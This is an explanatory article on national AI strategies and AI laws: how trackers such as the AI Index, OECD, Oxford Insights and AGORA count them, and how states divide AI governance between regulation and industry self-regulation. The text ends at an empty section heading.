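# National AI strategies and AI laws: how they are counted, and how countries divide responsibility between industry and the state

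## Strategies, laws and the databases that track them

A national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy is a document in which a national government sets aims for AI across sectors and names measures to reach them. Governments began to adopt such strategies around 2017. Since then they have also passed statutes on AI and issued decrees, agency rules and guidelines, so a country's AI policy now usually consists of documents with very different legal force. Several organisations keep trackers, which are databases or yearly reports that list or count these documents by country. Newspapers and ministries often use figures from trackers when they report that one country is ahead of another in governing AI.

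### The ladder of documents

The documents differ in who issues them and whom they bind. They can be roughly ranked by legal force, from statements of intent to rules that a court can enforce against a company.

A strategy is the least concrete kind of AI policy and sets out a country's aims. Canada's current strategy, *AI for All*, dates from June 2026. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, an international database of AI policies, summarises its six pillars, including skills, business adoption of AI and domestic computing infrastructure. An action plan is more practical and sets out the tasks that should follow from the aims. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, covering innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Titles are an unreliable guide to which kind of document a government has published. The timeline in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter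 of the yearly AI Index report, describes the American plan as "a broad AI strategy".

A guideline advises people on how to build or use AI but carries no penalties. Malaysia's *National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics* is one of many listed in the *Appendix* from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), which gives the status, as of 31 July 2025, of the AI strategies, policies and laws that CNTI reviewed.

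An executive order or decree lets the head of the executive give instructions without a vote in the legislature. In January 2025, the US president used an executive order to rescind earlier AI directives and make removing regulatory barriers federal policy. A later president can rescind that order with another one.

Regulators issue agency rules under powers they already hold, and these rules can bind private firms. In March 2025, for example, Chinese regulators finalised a rule that requires companies to label AI-generated text, images and video. A statute needs a legislature's vote. One example is Italy's Law No. 132 of 2025, which sets principles for the use of AI and penalties for certain unlawful uses.

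The Italian law complements the EU's AI Act, which is an EU regulation, a level of law above national law that exists only in the European Union. An EU regulation binds all member states directly, and firms must obey it even if no national parliament has passed a matching law. (In American usage a "regulation" is an agency rule, which causes some confusion in comparisons.) The AI Act's first provisions, which ban certain uses such as some forms of predictive policing and emotion recognition, took effect in February 2025.

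Lawyers divide this material into hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of binding rules that a public authority can enforce, for instance with a fine. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes, standards and pledges that no court or agency enforces directly, and it usually includes the rules an industry writes for itself. Soft law often supports hard law. In July 2025, for example, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with their binding duties under the AI Act. Soft law can also precede binding rules. The *Policy Tracker* of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, describes a non-binding Chinese governance framework on AI agents, cyber threats and loss of control that may shape later standards and regulation.

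A document's legal form is a weak guide to how strict it is. Japan's 2025 AI statute mainly organises the state. It defines the responsibilities of government bodies, research institutions and businesses, creates a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan. Chile approved an update of its national AI policy by decree, so a single text is both a policy and a legal act. Montana's Right to Compute Act is also hard law, but it bars the state government from unduly restricting residents' lawful use of computing resources. A count of AI laws meant to measure regulation would include this act along with the bans.

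### How national strategies began and spread

Countries usually begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later, if at all, according to the *Global AI Legislation Tracker* kept by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) identifies Canada's strategy of March 2017 as the first national AI strategy. Dutton wrote the report for CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that led the first phase of that strategy and so had an interest in the subject, though the report's list is long and specific. It names 18 national and regional strategies as of November 2018, when ten more governments had announced plans to write one. Nine of the 18 had funding and specific policies, and the other nine were "guiding" documents that set objectives for later. Funding ranged from less than US$25 million in Australia to nearly US$2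 billion in South Korea. Most of these early strategies concentrated on research or on getting AI into industry, and inclusion received the least attention of the eight policy areas that Dutton compared. The list excludes the United States because Dutton counted only coordinated policies and judged that the American ones were not coordinated.

The later growth has come largely from poorer countries. Stanford HAI reports that more than half of the strategies governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and Costa Rica. Richer countries add new strategies more slowly and spend more effort revising old ones. Malta, for example, updated its strategy to fit the AI Act. These data record only publication, so the map does not distinguish governments that carry out their strategies from those that do not.

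Governments want country comparisons partly to measure themselves against others and partly for publicity. In December 2025 the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, a Ukrainian government centre, announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) that Ukraine had climbed to 40th of 195 in the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services*, a Saudi official credited the kingdom's first place in its region to a deliberate approach across the whole of government. Companies that sell in many countries need to know which rules apply in each. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) lists such companies among the tracker's intended users, along with officials who draft rules and journalists who want context for a new rule.

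Publicity of this kind deserves some caution because the Oxford Insights ranking changed its method for the 2025 edition. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) measured more broadly how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, using a new set of indicators. A country could therefore rise or fall in the 2025 edition without having changed its policy. It is hard to know how much of Ukraine's gain, or of China's jump from 23rd to 8th, comes from the new method.

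### The main trackers

Five trackers come up again and again in comparisons of AI policy, and all five show signs of upkeep in 2026.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the Policy Navigator, which has replaced its older AI policy database. The Navigator holds more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. It relies partly on national contact points, the officials who report on their own government's policies. It already includes Canada's June 2026 strategy.

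Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the AI Index. The 2026 edition maps national AI strategies and counts AI laws enacted in the G20, the group of large economies. The strategy map builds on data from Oxford Insights, and the count of laws builds on data from Digital Policy Alert, so the AI Index's agreement with either source is not independent confirmation.

Oxford Insights scores 195 governments on 69 indicators, so its index is more a ranking of general readiness than a list of documents. It makes its money by advising governments, including some that it ranks. In August 2026 it invited governments to submit evidence for the index, which should fill gaps but may favour ministries with enough staff to prepare submissions.

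Digital Policy Alert belongs to a Swiss non-profit, the St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story*, its team has recorded policy changes that affect the digital economy since 2021, covering subjects including AI, competition and data governance. Giardini, its associate director, puts the total at more than 10,000 interventions. Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup July 2026* (2026) draws on Digital Policy Alert's daily record of the G20 countries.

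The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) collects the texts of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, both proposed and enacted, and adds summaries and thematic tags. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, maintains the archive and released version 1.30.0 in June 2026 (*AGORA Dataset*, 2026).

### Three choices behind every count

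To count the entries in any of these lists, a researcher has to make three decisions on which reasonable people differ: what qualifies (the definition), what adds one to the total (the unit of count) and where to look (the coverage).

Counts depend first on which documents qualify. AGORA's staff include a document only if it addresses AI "directly and substantively". Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that this rule excludes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, although the act applies to a biased hiring program as much as to a biased manager, but includes a recent federal guidance document that applies the act to AI. The staff defend the rule on practical grounds, because the body of older law that might affect AI has no clear limit. Counts also depend on whether proposals qualify. CNTI lists fourteen documents for Argentina, all of them bills still before one of the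 two chambers in July 2025, so a researcher would count fourteen if proposals qualify and none if only enacted laws do.

The choice of what to count as one item matters most for omnibus laws, which cover many subjects in a single act. The AI Index counts an omnibus law with several AI provisions as one law. AGORA's annotators split the yearly US defence authorisation act, a huge statute with AI provisions scattered through it, into separate documents. The OECD counts "initiatives", so Canada's national strategy, a municipal ordinance from Escobar in Argentina and an online service with a chatbot for people in intellectual property disputes are one entry each. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a tally from the older database, leaves out blank and duplicate records, such as the second entry for Argentina's national AI plan.

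Coverage is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a country that nobody searched looks the same in a table as a country with no laws. Peru has had a law to promote AI since 2023, but the AI Index's law count cannot include it because Peru is not in the G20. A count can also miss laws by leaving out a level of government. In 2025 alone, US state legislatures passed 150 AI-related bills, while Congress passed 25 in the whole decade from 2016. AGORA leans heavily towards American texts, and MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which classified about 1,000 of its documents, warns that the patterns it found reflect that particular collection. Secrecy can also narrow coverage. Iida and colleagues believe their index understates China, because the government's initiatives are hard to observe from outside.

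A hypothetical country shows how these choices combine. In one year, its parliament passes a budget act with three sections on AI: a research fund, a ban on fake election videos and a duty on ministries to test their software. The banking regulator issues a rule with one provision on lending algorithms, and two provinces each pass a law with one provision on chatbots. Counter A counts each national statute that deals with AI once. Counter B counts every binding provision on AI, whichever public body adopted it.

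| What the country adopted | Counter A | Counter B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget act with three AI sections | 1 | 3 |
| Banking regulator's rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two provincial laws | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1** | **6** |

Each choice accounts for part of the gap. If Counter A changed only its unit, from statutes to provisions, its total would be 3. If it only widened its definition to include agency rules, the total would be 2, and if it only widened its coverage to include the provinces, the total would be 3. Suppose a neighbouring country passes four national AI statutes, with one provision each, and nothing else. Both counters would give it 4. The neighbour would then rank well ahead of the first country in Counter A's count but behind it in Counter B's, though neither counter has made a mistake.

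## What counts as a national AI strategy

Researchers who looked at the same governments at the same date have reached very different totals for national AI strategies, even though strategies seem easier to count than laws because most countries have only one or two. The total depends largely on which tests a document has to pass. A researcher can require that a government adopted the document, and that it covers the whole economy, stands alone, is final, is still in force, and contains measures as well as aims. None of the lists compared below applies all six tests.

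### The tests and what they cost

Requiring that a government adopted the document excludes plans by think tanks and industry groups, which don't commit anyone in office. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, left out countries that had only unofficial strategies. Governments adopt documents in different ways, which makes the requirement harder to apply. A cabinet may vote on the document, or a minister may simply publish it. Names also vary. For example, trackers list Rwanda's National AI Policy as a strategy. In June 2026, Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI agency that builds on the policy (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026).

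Counting only plans for the whole economy ensures that researchers compare similar plans, and it excludes narrower ones, such as a plan for AI in hospitals. But much of a government's AI policy may be in these narrower plans. Canada published a separate strategy for its federal public service in 2025, and the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores central governments on plans of that type. A country with good plans for health, farming and the civil service but no general plan would be counted as having no strategy.

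Counting only standalone documents makes searching much easier and identifies governments that gave AI separate attention. But it can exclude small administrations, which may not have the staff to write a plan for each technology and so cover AI in a broader digital strategy.

Counting drafts is risky because a government can rewrite or drop them, but a list of only final versions can run months or years behind what ministries are doing. Nigeria shows how confusing the distinction can be. Tashkent Times' account of the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights includes Nigeria among the countries that formalised their AI plans that year. The 2025 edition, by Iida and colleagues, also includes Nigeria's strategy among those released in the past year. A draft in one year and a final text in the next would explain why Nigeria appears in both.

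A list of national AI strategies can only grow unless its compilers check whether each strategy is still in force and remove plans that have expired or that a new government has dropped. This check takes judgement, since governments seldom announce that they have stopped following a strategy.

Requiring measures as well as aims excludes documents that only state a vision, but it leaves open how much is enough. In the worksheet for its AI Policy Toolkit, a self-assessment for governments, OECD (2026) asks separately whether a country has a national AI strategy, whether the strategy defines responsibilities, timelines and monitoring, and whether it has a multi-year budget. Cyprus, for example, approved a new strategy to 2032 in November 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus approves its AI strategy. Now it must fund it* (2026) reports that the final text clarifies responsibilities but leaves major costs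 to a later action plan. A researcher who required funded measures would have to exclude the strategy until that plan appears. The number of measures also varies widely among strategies that contain them, from 10 in Austria's to 219 in China's by Djeffal and colleagues' count.

### From 51 states to 22

Djeffal and colleagues began with the 51 states that belong to the EU, the OECD or the G20. When they stopped collecting data at the end of 2020, 13 of these had no official AI strategy, which left 38. They then removed 16 countries whose plans covered a single sector, formed part of a broader document or lacked government approval. They added the EU itself to the remaining 22, for a total of 23 texts.

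Both 75% (38 of 51) and 43% (22 of 51) are therefore fair figures for the share of these states that had an AI strategy at the end of 2020. They differ only because the second is based on stricter tests.

Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives a rough idea of which countries the stricter tests excluded. It dates the strategies of 47 countries to 2020 or before. Of these countries, 36 belong to the EU, the OECD or the G20, which is close to the 38 that Djeffal and colleagues had before they applied those tests. Only 20 of the 36 are in their final sample, and the missing 16 include Canada, India, Spain and Switzerland. Canada is the most surprising omission, because both Dutton and Stanford name its 2017 strategy as the world's first. The most likely reason is the whole-economy test, since the 2017 programme dealt mainly with research and talent.

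The tests also left no Latin American or African country in the sample, although Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico all appear on Stanford's list by 2020. Fifteen of the 22 remaining countries are EU members, so the results describe a mostly European group of strategies. Djeffal and colleagues call for a larger sample with more countries from the Global South.

### What the trackers count

The main trackers use different rules, so nobody can simply line up their totals.

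| Tracker | What it counts | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2024 (Stanford) | Countries with a released strategy; those still writing one are in a separate list | 75 in January 2024 |
| AI Index 2026 | Countries with a published strategy, by year; "in development" is a separate status | No world total |
| Oxford Insights 2025 (Iida and colleagues) | For sub-Saharan Africa, countries with a strategy in place or under development | 29 in that region |
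| *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* | AI policy initiatives of any kind | Entries from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations |

In 2024, Stanford's team defined a national AI strategy as a government's policy plan to guide the development and deployment of AI in its country. They searched government websites, the OECD's database and news reports, and warned that they might have missed some strategies. Their list of 75 strategies includes Hong Kong but not the EU. It has 24 strategies from 2019, the peak year, and eight from 2023.

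Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from Oxford Insights instead. Its map shows the year of each strategy and has separate labels for "in development", "no strategy" and "NA". Oxford Insights has tended to count unfinished work more readily. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an earlier version of its Government AI Readiness Index had an indicator for whether a country had a national strategy or was creating one. Digital Watch's *2021 Government AI Readiness Index released* reports that 30% of the 160 countries in the 2021 index had a strategy and 9% were working on one. That is about 48 countries, or about 62 if work in progress counts.

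The OECD counts initiatives, so its totals are far larger than counts of strategies alone. In March 2025 its older database, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), held over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. Its successor, the Navigator, also lists documents that are only partly about AI, such as Slovakia's plan for digitising its public administration.

Differences in rules and dates, and some plain errors, lead to conflicting entries for individual countries.

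| Country | On one list | On another |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Released in 2018 (Stanford) | Under development (Stanford HAI) |
| Ghana | Released in 2022 (Stanford) | Formalised in 2024 (Oxford Insights, in Tashkent Times) |
| Canada | Released in 2017 (Stanford) | Not in the end-2020 sample (Djeffal and colleagues) |
| South Korea | Missing (Stanford) | In the end-2020 sample (Djeffal and colleagues) |

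The Korean entry looks like a mix-up, because Stanford's list has a North Korean strategy under 2020 and no South Korean one at all.

The differences over West Africa are harder to explain. ICTworks, a website on technology in developing countries, carries the African chapter of the 2023 Oxford Insights index. The chapter lists new strategies from Senegal, Benin and Rwanda as the first in mainland sub-Saharan Africa, and Mauritius as the only country in the region that already had one. Stanford dates Sierra Leone's strategy to 2019 and Ghana's to 2022, and in January 2024 it still listed Senegal's as in development. The two sources therefore give different timelines for African adoption, probably because the teams disagreed about which documents were final or official.

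### Hard cases

The United Kingdom was one of the 13 states without an official strategy in Djeffal and colleagues' count, although their article quotes a British document on AI from 2018. Britain published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, so a count of countries with strategies would now include it. In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026), in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, describe as Britain's "foundational AI strategy". A playbook for the public sector and a roadmap for computing capacity came out in the same year. It is not obvious whether the 2021 strategy is still in force beside these documents, so a count by document could give Britain one strategy or several.

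The Netherlands has published a similar collection of documents since its 2019 action plan, including a vision on generative AI in 2024. It met every criterion that Djeffal and colleagues set. Yet Heijmans and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Dutch foreign ministry, think the country still needs a government-wide structure to make a comprehensive strategy possible. A document can therefore count as a strategy when a government adopts it but seem incomplete a few years later.

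America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 passes most of the tests despite its title. The White House issued it, it covers far more than one sector, and it was accompanied by three executive orders on data centres, exports and government procurement. Iida and colleagues treat it as a renewal of the country's strategic vision. Sources agree less about earlier years. Dutton left the United States out in 2018 for lack of coordination, while Stanford dates an American strategy to 2019. The 2025 plan is weakest on the test of being in force, because it rests on the president's authority and a successor could discard it.

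The EU's plans are not national strategies in the strict sense, since no national government adopted them, but leaving them out would be odd because they affect policy in 27 countries. Djeffal and colleagues gave the EU its own row, which seems the best solution. Adding the EU's measures to those of its members could count a joint programme twice. Researchers also have to choose which EU document to use. In 2025 the European Commission had a general AI Continent Action Plan, an Apply AI Strategy to speed up adoption in key industries, and a strategy for AI in science. Only the first clearly covers the whole economy. EU and national policies are also hard to separate in practice. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) published reports, written with the OECD, that monitor AI policies in the EU to inform and follow up the Apply AI Strategy.

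Tonga and the Solomon Islands cover AI in broader digital strategies. Iida and colleagues report this as a sign of interest, but describe most small Pacific states as lacking a national AI strategy. Mauritius has had a separate AI strategy since 2018, and its recent blueprint for digital transformation also has a section on AI and mentions a future revision of the strategy. A tracker that accepts only stand-alone documents would therefore count the 2018 strategy but omit the newer blueprint.

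South Africa is a borderline case between having a draft strategy and having none. Its cabinet approved a draft National AI Policy for public comment, and the government published it in the official gazette on 10 April 2026. News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist. The communications minister announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. The cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the gazette notice to 12 June. The draft therefore remained legally in place for almost seven weeks after the minister's announcement. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March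 2027, Official Says*, reports that the next draft will stay private until the cabinet approves it for comment.

The AI Index 2026 describes South Africa's strategy as under development. The World Bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy, published with its *World Development Report 2026*, leaves the country out. In *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, Whitehead (2026) calls this a direct consequence of the policy's collapse. That may be too strong, because the public had until 10 June to comment, so even without the collapse the policy would probably still have been a draft when the Bank drew its map. South Africa would then have been included only if the Bank counts drafts.

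Plans usually lapse more quietly. Mexico's change from "released" to "under development" suggests that the AI Index no longer counts its 2018 plan. Türkiye's case is less clear. Stanford dates the country's strategy to 2021, but Iida and colleagues report that commitments from several years ago remain unfulfilled. A tracker that records publication will still count such a plan.

Updates can inflate a count of national AI strategies without any new country adopting one. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) reports that Canada's 2026 strategy sets out a ten-year approach. A list of documents counts Canada twice, while a list of countries counts it once, under 2017 or 2026 depending on whether the tracker records the first strategy or the latest. Chile, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay have also launched updated documents, and Peru has committed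 itself to "biannual updates", each of which would count as a new strategy on a list of documents. Comparisons between countries are safer if they count each country once and record the dates of its first and latest strategies.

### The spread to lower-income countries

Few of the poorer countries behind the recent growth in national AI strategies are low-income. *Government AI Readiness 2022* (2023), an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index, already found that middle-income countries dominated work on strategies. Of the three African newcomers in the 2023 edition, Rwanda is low-income, and Senegal and Benin are lower-middle-income. For 2024, Tashkent Times' account of the index names Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia, all lower-middle-income. Iida and colleagues add Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. Rwanda is the only low-income country among these ten. Stanford HAI calls many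 of the 2024 newcomers "emerging economies", a broad label that can hide how few of them are low-income.

The figure of 29 sub-Saharan countries includes both finished and unfinished strategies, so saying that "29 African countries have AI strategies" would overstate the number by an unknown amount. The strategies' content is also uneven. Iida and colleagues found actionable objectives in all the new strategies from the region. Thirteen countries there had committed in their strategies to monitoring risks, but only four had a detailed method for assessing them.

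In 2026, Rwanda moved from a policy to a dedicated agency, while South Africa went back to drafting. Fiji plans to introduce its first national strategy in 2027.

Stanford HAI names international cooperation, technical assistance and policy diffusion, in which governments borrow from one another, as important influences on the spread of national AI strategies. CoinGeek's *African countries bracing for AI adoption amid glaring challenges* quotes the Oxford Insights index, which cites Rwanda and Senegal as evidence that "international organisations can be influential" in helping African countries create strategies. Regional bodies also provide models. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, which Kenya's national strategy calls a robust framework for responsible use. Caribbean governments worked on a policy roadmap with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and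 culture.

A strategy written with such help is still genuine, and a small ministry may have no other way to write one, but the help affects what a count of strategies measures. The year a country adopts its strategy may depend on when a donor offered support, and countries that start from the same model text may produce similar strategies without having reached the same conclusions independently. Oxford Insights is paid to advise governments, so it has some interest in presenting assistance favourably.

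### What it means to have no strategy

Djeffal and colleagues suggest that a country may lack a strategy because of a deliberate laissez-faire policy, low state capacity, little domestic AI development, or a general slowness in digital matters. They did not test these explanations, and some cases fit more than one.

Afghanistan and Turkmenistan come closest to doing nothing. Iida and colleagues report that neither government has produced a strategy, an action plan or any broader approach, and that few policy discussions there have featured AI. Elsewhere, capacity matters. The Oxford Insights text on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site argues that some governments in developing countries have limited means to build AI into public services, so few are ready to publish a vision for it. But Rwanda shows that a low income does not rule out a strategy. A World Bank blog post describes it as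 the only low-income country to qualify as an "AI overperformer" in a study of readiness, with a Responsible AI Office and privacy laws in line with international standards. Rwanda had help, though, and one country cannot show that capacity is unimportant.

New Zealand was the last OECD member without an AI strategy until it published one in 2025, although it did not lack the capacity to produce one. Stanford's list shows the country working on a strategy from 2021. A government that had decided against a strategy would be unlikely to spend four years preparing one, so low priority or slow administration seems a better explanation for the delay than an objection in principle.

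The lack of a strategy is also weak evidence of a laissez-faire policy because hands-off governments publish strategies too. Heijmans and colleagues describe the British attitude to AI as laissez-faire, yet Britain has published both a national strategy and an action plan. A government without a strategy may also be fairly active. South Africa had no final strategy but scored highest in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2025 Oxford Insights index. To tell whether a missing strategy reflects a choice or a lack of means, a researcher has to look at other evidence, such as budgets, agencies, existing rules and ministers' stated reasons.

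The answers a tracker allows can make it easier or harder to tell whether a country has no strategy. The AI Index 2026 separates "no strategy" from "NA". The OECD's worksheet puts "no" and "don't know" in the same box, so a tick there could come from a government that decided against a strategy or from an official who was unsure whether one existed.

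## Self-regulation and the other roles a state can take

Two governments can both publish a national AI strategy but take very different roles. One may fund laboratories and buy what they make, while the other leaves AI to private firms and acts only when a market fails badly. Djeffal and colleagues derive four state roles from two dimensions. The first is how strongly the government intervenes, from giving private actors as much room as possible to taking an active part in developing AI. The second is whether the government concentrates on controlling the risks of AI or on stimulating its development and use.

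A government that intervenes strongly to stimulate AI is called an entrepreneurial state. The term comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argued that countries can innovate well when the state takes the main financial risk. Such a state starts research and infrastructure projects, helps design particular systems and may be their main customer. A market-oriented state also wants more AI but expects companies to supply it, and limits itself to soft, market-friendly measures unless a market fails severely.

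A regulatory state intervenes strongly to control risk, setting binding rules before harm occurs. A self-regulation-promoting state also aims to control risk but leaves the work to industry. The state brings companies together, monitors what they do and may certify the result, for example with a quality seal.

To find these roles in strategies, Djeffal and colleagues divided policy instruments into nine kinds and stated which kinds they expected a state in each role to use often or seldom.

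| State role | Intervention and aim | Uses often | Uses seldom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurial | Strong, to stimulate | Plans and guidelines, public investment, networks, public outreach | – |
| Market-oriented | Weak, to stimulate | Financial incentives, certificates and labels | Direct regulation, public investment |
| Regulatory | Strong, to control risk | Direct regulation, institutions, data collection and monitoring | Networks |
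| Self-regulation-promoting | Weak, to control risk | Networks, certificates and labels | Direct regulation, plans and guidelines, public investment, institutions |

Institutions here are bodies such as ethics councils and oversight boards, and networks are hubs and forums where firms, researchers and officials meet. A row omits a kind of instrument when the researchers had no clear expectation about it. The roles are ideal types, deliberate simplifications that no real government matches exactly. A government can also play several roles at once. It might pay for supercomputers, as an entrepreneurial state would, and leave chatbot safety to an industry code.

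The scheme does not clearly separate market-oriented states from self-regulation-promoting ones, which affects any result drawn from it. The first aim for growth and the second for restraint, but both are expected to use many certificates and labels and to avoid direct regulation and public investment. No instrument is common in one role and rare in the other. A strategy that resembles one of these roles will therefore tend to resemble the other, whatever its government's aim.

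### Four ideas that people often merge

Commentators call several arrangements "hands-off" even though they place very different demands on companies. Suppose a country worries that employers are using biased software to screen job applicants. Under self-regulation, the software makers write a code for testing their products and apply it to themselves. Under market orientation, the government leaves the matter to buyers and perhaps offers a tax break to firms that adopt the software, so nobody has to test anything. Under co-regulation, a law requires the makers to have a testing code, and a regulator can fine a maker that breaks it.

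Deregulation is a change in the rules and can lead to any of these arrangements. In the example, the legislature would deregulate by repealing an existing testing duty. The makers might then write a code of their own or stop testing.

The United States shows why deregulation and self-regulation need separate names. In January 2025 the new president rescinded earlier AI directives. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government did not undo the voluntary promises AI companies had made to the White House under the previous administration, so those promises remained in place, at least on paper.

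California has a clear example of co-regulation. Its law SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, a company policy that describes how the firm finds and manages catastrophic risks. The law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also ties company frameworks to legal duties.)

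This design gives a firm some reason to promise little, because it can only break promises it has made. Firms can also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic, an American AI developer, has a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund mention in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory obligations.

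### Bradford's three models

Many comparisons of AI policy instead use three models from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023). Bradford describes an American market-driven model, in which the government trusts companies and limits its own role; a Chinese state-driven model, in which the government uses technology for economic growth and political control; and a European rights-driven model, in which the government intervenes to protect individual rights and democracy. The models cover digital policy as a whole, not only AI.

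Bradford's three models differ mainly in whose interests come first, while the four state roles differ in what a government does. Bradford's models therefore separate China from the EU much better. China's rule on labelling AI-generated content and the EU's AI Act would both count as direct regulation in a tally of instruments, which would not show whether a rule protects citizens from abuse or a government from its critics.

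The four roles distinguish forms of state restraint better than Bradford's models do. A government that wants AI firms to grow and one that asks them to regulate themselves both look market-driven in her models. Her state-driven model likewise combines public investment with tight control, which the four roles separate. The roles are also easier to apply to smaller countries, because a researcher can measure how closely any strategy fits each role. Bradford built her models around three large powers, so most other countries have to be described as mixtures of them.

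### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation usually argue that law is too slow for AI, that firms know more than officials, that early rules suppress innovation, and that reputation keeps firms honest. The first three are mostly reasons to doubt the state, and only the argument from reputation gives a reason to expect that companies will restrain themselves.

Legislatures can take years to pass a statute, while AI developers release new models within months. Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, calls this gap the pacing problem. In *Governing Emerging Technologies Through Soft Law* (2020), Marchant, Tournas and Gutierrez see soft law as part of the solution, because an industry can adopt and revise it without a vote in parliament. Companies can make such revisions quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and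 May 2026, four of them within about three months, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, disputes the premise in *Constitutional Democracy and Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Nemitz argues that a law need not name particular technologies, and that the EU's data protection regulation can cover new products because its terms are general. Nemitz also thinks that rules on matters this important need the legitimacy of a democratic process, which company codes lack. Firms can also loosen their own rules as quickly as they tighten them, and Stelling and colleagues found company frameworks that had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

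A defender of self-regulation can reply that soft law comes first and hard law follows. The companies that made promises to the White House intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. The history supports this reply, but the reply justifies self-regulation only as a step toward law.

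One argument for self-regulation is that developers know more about AI than governments do, since they see a model long before any ministry does and employ most of the people who understand it. Djeffal and colleagues trace the view that governments lack the expertise to make prudent decisions about AI to Marchant and to Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017) recommends a "light-touch approach".

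Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) compares AI developers with doctors, who also follow ethical principles that their own profession wrote. Doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them formal duties. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways to turn principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can punish them. AI development has little of this, so a developer who knows that a product is risky may still have strong reasons to sell it.

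Developers' knowledge also has gaps. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models become available before longer laboratory studies finish. A regulator without access would know even less, which is a fair argument for self-regulation but also one for giving regulators access. Anthropic's chief executive proposes something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to provide for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's.

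Thierer and colleagues make the best-known case against early rules. They favour "permissionless innovation", under which developers may experiment by default and the law deals with harms mostly after they appear, through liability suits and existing statutes. Lawmakers who write rules early have to guess which dangers will matter, and nobody can identify the useful products that those rules prevented.

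Waiting for evidence of harm works better for some harms than for others. If a hiring program discriminates, a court can compensate the applicants and the maker can fix the program. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries learned from their accidents in this way, but that an AI-enabled biological weapon or a loss of control over an AI system could do large-scale, irreversible damage. Waiting is a poor plan for such harms. Regulatory sandboxes partly address the worry about innovation by letting firms try products under supervision while officials learn whether the law needs changing. Djeffal and colleagues found sandboxes in many national strategies.

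The remaining incentive is reputation. Amodei calls this mechanism a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Amodei concedes that commercial competition pushes companies the other way, but thinks the pressure from reputation is strong enough to counteract it.

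Critics answer that a firm can earn a good name more easily by talking about ethics than by changing its products. Radu (2021) describes this criticism, usually called "ethics washing", in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*. The term means using ethical language to avoid regulation. Concern for its reputation can restrain a company only if outsiders can see what it does and care enough to act on it. Whether outsiders meet these conditions is partly an empirical question, and companies have now made enough public promises to test it.

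### What companies promised and what they did

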